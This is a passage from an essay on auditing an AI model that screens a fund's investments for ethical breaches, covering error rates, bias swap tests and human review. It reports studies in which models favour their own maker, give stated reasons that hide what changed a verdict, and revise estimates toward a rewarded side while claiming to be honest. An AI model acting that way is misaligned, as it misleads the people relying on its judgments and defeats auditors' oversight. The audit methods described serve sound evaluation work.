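If a model was trained on the Council's recommendations, its score on those cases would partly measure memory, a problem known as test-set contamination. One remedy is to test the model on cases decided after its training ended. If it gets 95% of the older cases right and 75% of the newer ones, the second figure is the better guide to how it will handle new companies, provided the cases are equally difficult. The auditor also has to turn off web search, or limit it to documents from before the decision, so that the model can't look up the answer.

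Norway has few new public cases while the Council keeps its risk assessments confidential. The Council still publishes recommendations to lift an exclusion or end an observation, but these mostly concern companies that have improved. An auditor working for Norges Bank could also use the confidential assessments.

The other remedy is to disguise the companies, but removing the name is often not enough. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), models read news stories without company names and chose the company from four candidates. The commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each candidate generates. Choosing from four names is easier than naming the company unprompted, and a model that recognises a company has not necessarily learned the verdict on it. For a famous exclusion, though, it probably has. A model given a description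 of bulldozers sold to the American authorities and modified for an army will identify Caterpillar, and may well recall Norway's decision to exclude it.

Removing more details can make a file harder to judge. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs, which is a worse sign if the company is a retailer close to bankruptcy. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites research on earnings calls in which the information lost by anonymising usually outweighed the bias it removed.

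To disguise a company, changing details works better than deleting them. For example, Lorrin Gloves could become a maker of rubber boots in another town, with the same number of migrant workers and their passports still locked in an office. The auditor could then ask the model, in a separate run, which real company the file describes, and drop the cases it recognises.

### Missed cases and false alarms

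Suppose a fund invests in 7,200 companies, 72 of which breach a criterion. Its model correctly flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 58 | 356 | 414 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 6,772 | 6,786 |
| Total | 72 | 7,128 | 7,200 |

Only about one flag in seven is right. The fund can learn this from its own files, because staff review every flag. If each review takes an hour, checking the 356 false alarms takes one person about nine weeks.

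With a looser threshold, the model might catch 90% of offenders but wrongly flag 15% of other companies. It would then find about seven more offenders and raise about 713 more false alarms, which adds roughly 100 hours of work for each additional offender. A fund with over $2 trillion could easily afford this, but a small pension fund might not be able to.

The 14 missed cases are much harder to count. An auditor could investigate a random sample of 300 unflagged companies, but the chance that the sample contains no missed case is

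(1 − 14/6,786)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54

If a model missed 14 offenders among the 6,786 companies it didn't flag, an auditor who investigated a random sample of 300 of those companies would find none of the 14 about half the time. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample of that size rules out only miss rates above about 1% of the unflagged companies, because at a 1% rate the sample would contain no missed offenders about 5% of the time. A 1% rate would mean 68 missed offenders, more than the model caught. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 14, the auditor would have to investigate about 1,300 companies.

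A cheaper way to measure how many offenders the model catches is to disguise known offenders and mix them into the companies it screens. If the model flagged 40 of 50 planted offenders, its true catch rate on cases like these would probably be between 67% and 89%. That rate is likely to overstate how well the model catches offenders that nobody has found yet, because those are probably harder to detect.

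To find unknown offenders, the auditor should sample more heavily where they are likely to be. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged companies are in high-risk industries and countries, and these include ten of the 14 missed cases. If the auditor investigates 240 of these companies and 60 of the others, the chance of finding at least one missed case rises from about 47% to 94%, while the total stays at 300 investigations.

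The auditor then needs to weight the results. Each of the 240 companies represents about four in the high-risk group, so two missed cases among them would suggest about eight in the whole group. Each of the other 60 represents almost 100 companies. The auditor still needs those 60 in case the list of high-risk industries is wrong. The auditor should not ask the model under audit to draw up that list, since it could leave out the same industries it overlooks when screening. The investigations also need evidence the model did not have, such as interviews with workers, because an auditor who only rereads the same web pages may miss the same offenders.

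### Changing only the name, country or language

In a swap test, the auditor gives the model two copies of a file that differ only in one feature that should not affect the verdict. For example, one copy could name the company Lorrin Gloves and the other Smith & Sons. Some verdicts will change by chance, as they do when a fund repeats the same question, so the auditor has to check whether the changes are mostly in one direction.

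Suppose the auditor tests 500 files. The model flags ten companies only when they have the English-sounding name and 30 only when they have the foreign one. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used to find hidden biases in hiring and lending decisions, compares the two numbers:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the name made no difference, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. An auditor who tests ten features should require about 7.9 instead, because running more tests makes a false positive more likely. This result exceeds that threshold too. The foreign name adds 20 flags in 500 files, or four percentage points.

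Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran very large swap tests in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They wrote about 1,000 sentences for each of several tasks, such as detecting regulatory violations, and inserted the names of 1,200 companies. Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the right answer regardless of the company named. The 16 open-weight models they tested still favoured Western companies over those from the Global South, and penalised defence and pharmaceutical companies.

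The average differences were small. Western companies scored 0.045 standard deviations above the average company, and those from the Global South scored 0.023 below it. Famous names had much larger effects, such as 0.82 for Google. These figures compare scores for the same sentence with different company names, so they do not measure how many verdicts changed. If the evidence in a sentence was very clear, even Google's advantage might have barely changed the answer.

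The pattern still matters to a fund, because a model that favours famous Western names would miss more offenders among the fund's largest holdings and raise more false alarms in emerging markets. Asking in another language does not solve the problem, since the same preferences appeared in weaker form in Chinese and Russian. The bias also depended on the task. Financial companies scored above average on product quality but below average on regulatory violations, so a fund needs to test the model on its own criterion.

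Country swaps need more care because the country is sometimes relevant. If a court in one country has ordered factories to return workers' passports and a court in another has not, the risk of future abuse may differ. The auditor should change the country only where it is irrelevant to the criterion, and check that the new file is still plausible.

### The model's own maker

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude first, so these results are not a fair ranking of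 the models.

In another of their tests, which is closer to screening, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but carried the names of different models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT's. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, so a fund that adds such an instruction has to test whether it works.

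A fund that screens with Claude could test it for bias towards Anthropic by writing a file in which a contractor keeps the identity papers of workers who label data for an AI company. One copy would name Anthropic, and others would name OpenAI, Google and an invented company. The case should be close, because bias is less likely to change the verdict on a clear breach. The invented company would help show whether Claude is lenient towards all well-known AI developers, which a comparison of only those developers would miss.

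### Tracing claims to their sources

The auditor should take a sample of flags, check every factual claim in them against the document the model cites, and read the whole document to see what the model left out. The fund needs to save a copy of each source, since a local newspaper may later remove an article.

The auditor should do the same for some unflagged companies, using the log of pages the model opened. If the log for Lorrin contains only its English website, the search failed. If it contains the newspaper article about the passports, the model found the evidence and misjudged it.

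### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A model can cite true facts as its reasons even when something else changed its verdict. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications with identical finances but different religious affiliations. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other, and an analyst who read either reply would have seen a sensible discussion of debt. When its decision changed within a pair, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

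In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A simple keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A fund should therefore keep the traces if the developer provides them, because analysts who read only the final answer will miss many of these influences.

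Even a model's written reasoning can mislead an auditor. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would receive money if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often revised their estimates until they fell on that side, while repeatedly writing that the estimate was honest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning explains an answer only if its steps helped produce the answer, and that nobody can establish this just by reading them.

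An auditor can test a model's stated reason by changing the file it read. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, a model misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. The system identified two misleading labels in the code, "max" and "min", as a possible cause. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Each investigation cost one to two dollars. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped predict the effect of such edits.

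If the model's stated reason for flagging Lorrin is the passports, the auditor can remove any mention of them from the file and rerun the model 30 times. The passports mattered if the flags disappear, but flags that remain are harder to interpret, because the file may contain another good reason, such as illegal recruitment fees, which the auditor has to remove too. The auditor can also add an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an award for the company's annual report, and check whether it changes the verdict without appearing in the stated reasons.

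The true cause of a model's verdict may not matter much when the decision is about one company. If Lorrin locks away its workers' passports and the mandate forbids this, the fund has a good reason to exclude it, whatever led the model to flag it. The cause matters more across many companies, because a model could give a good reason for every flag and still overlook the same abuse at companies with more familiar names. Only a comparison between companies would show this.

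### Checking the human review

The staff review that Norges Bank Investment Management relies on is a safeguard only if reviewers do not simply defer to the model. There is early evidence of automation bias, but nobody seems to have published data on how often a fund's staff defer to a screening model. Each fund therefore has to test its own reviewers.

The share of flags that reviewers reject is a poor measure of how carefully they read. In the example above, about six flags in seven are wrong, so a reviewer who rejected every flag without reading it would be right 86% of the time. The auditor should plant some flags for real offenders and some with a persuasive summary that the documents do not support. A reviewer who rejects the first kind or accepts the second is not reading the evidence closely. Somebody outside the team should keep the list of planted cases and make sure nobody trades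 on them.

An auditor needs a separate test of whether reviewers defer to the model when it finds no breach, because staff don't normally open the files of unflagged companies. Suppose the auditor chooses 40 files on offenders that the model wrongly cleared and randomly divides the reviewers into two groups. The group that sees only the documents recognises the breach in 30 of the files. The group that also sees the model's answer, "no breach found", recognises it in 18, so seeing the answer made reviewers miss 12 more offenders.

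A fund that got such a result could have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the model's. This takes longer, so a fund with hundreds of flags might do it only for a random sample of them. The fund could also give reviewers more time and check whether those with the longest queues make the most mistakes.

### Repeating the audit after every update

An audit applies only to the version of the screen that the auditor tested. When the fund changes the model, the prompt or the sources, it should run the old and new versions on the same companies and compare the results company by company, because the totals can match even when the two versions miss different offenders. Both versions could catch 58 of the 72 offenders, but the new one might catch all 14 that the old one missed and miss 14 that the old one caught. Staff who had learned where the old version tended to fail would then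 check the wrong companies.

Test cases also become less useful over time. Each new model has learned from more recent text, so cases that were not in the last version's training data may be in the next one's. Staff who keep adjusting the prompt until it passes a test may end up with a prompt that works only for those cases. The auditor should keep some cases secret, use them only for the final test and replace them regularly.

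Between full audits, running a small fixed set of files every week would catch large changes that a developer makes to a hosted model without renaming it. At the 15 cents per company that Kokubu paid to score reports, the computing for running 500 files ten times would cost about $750. Most of the expense is paying people to find the cases and investigate the unflagged companies.

### What an investor can publish

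Giving an independent auditor full access and publishing a shorter report would protect most legitimate secrets. Norway already has a suitable body in Norges Bank's Supervisory Council, which oversees the bank and reports to parliament. According to the council's *Report for 2025* (2026), the fund's manager rates its AI risk as moderate but considers this assessment very uncertain. The council receives regular reports on AI and has asked questions about it, but its report describes no test of the screening model's accuracy, and none of the council's three planned reviews for 2026 is specifically about AI.

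The Supervisory Council may examine the processes behind the bank's discretionary decisions, but may not review the decisions themselves. An accuracy test of the screening model would fit that role. The Council has hired outside consultants to examine the bank's IT management, and could do the same for the model.

The fund should decide what to make public by asking what a company could do with the information. If Lorrin learns that the fund treats confiscated passports as a sign of forced labour, it can give them back, as the fund wants. But knowing that the model searches for the word "passport" would let Lorrin evade the search by writing "travel documents" instead. The fund can therefore publish its criteria, the developer's name, the number of flags and rejections, the estimated catch rate with its margin of error, and the results of the swap tests. It should keep its search terms, sources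 and current test cases secret.

Some useful results are risky to publish in detail. If an audit found that the model missed most cases reported only in Burmese, factories in Myanmar would learn from the published result that the model was unlikely to catch them. Publishing the exact model version is also risky, because a company could run drafts of its sustainability report through the same model until one passed. The fund could publish the model version and prompt once it has replaced both.

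None of this would replace the reasons that the Council on Ethics used to publish. Its recommendations often followed months or years of investigation, and other investors relied on them. In a May 2026 Reuters report by Fouche, an environmental campaigner said that even Danish pension funds "lean on" what the Norwegian fund says. Stoltenberg told Reuters that having to publish a reason "creates some dilemmas", but the Gjedrem committee has since proposed keeping the reasons public.

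People's stated reasons may also leave out what influenced them, and nobody can repeat the Council's deliberations with one sentence removed, so a model is easier to audit in that respect. But the Council's members put their names to their reasons. The company could dispute those reasons, and the members had to explain themselves if they treated the next company differently. If a fund publishes a model's reasons for an exclusion, a named person should check them, adopt them and answer for them in the same way.

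A model can also write reasons for every company it clears, which the Council never had time to do. These reasons would help an auditor look for missed cases, but the fund should not publish them, because Lorrin could learn from them that nobody had found the newspaper article.
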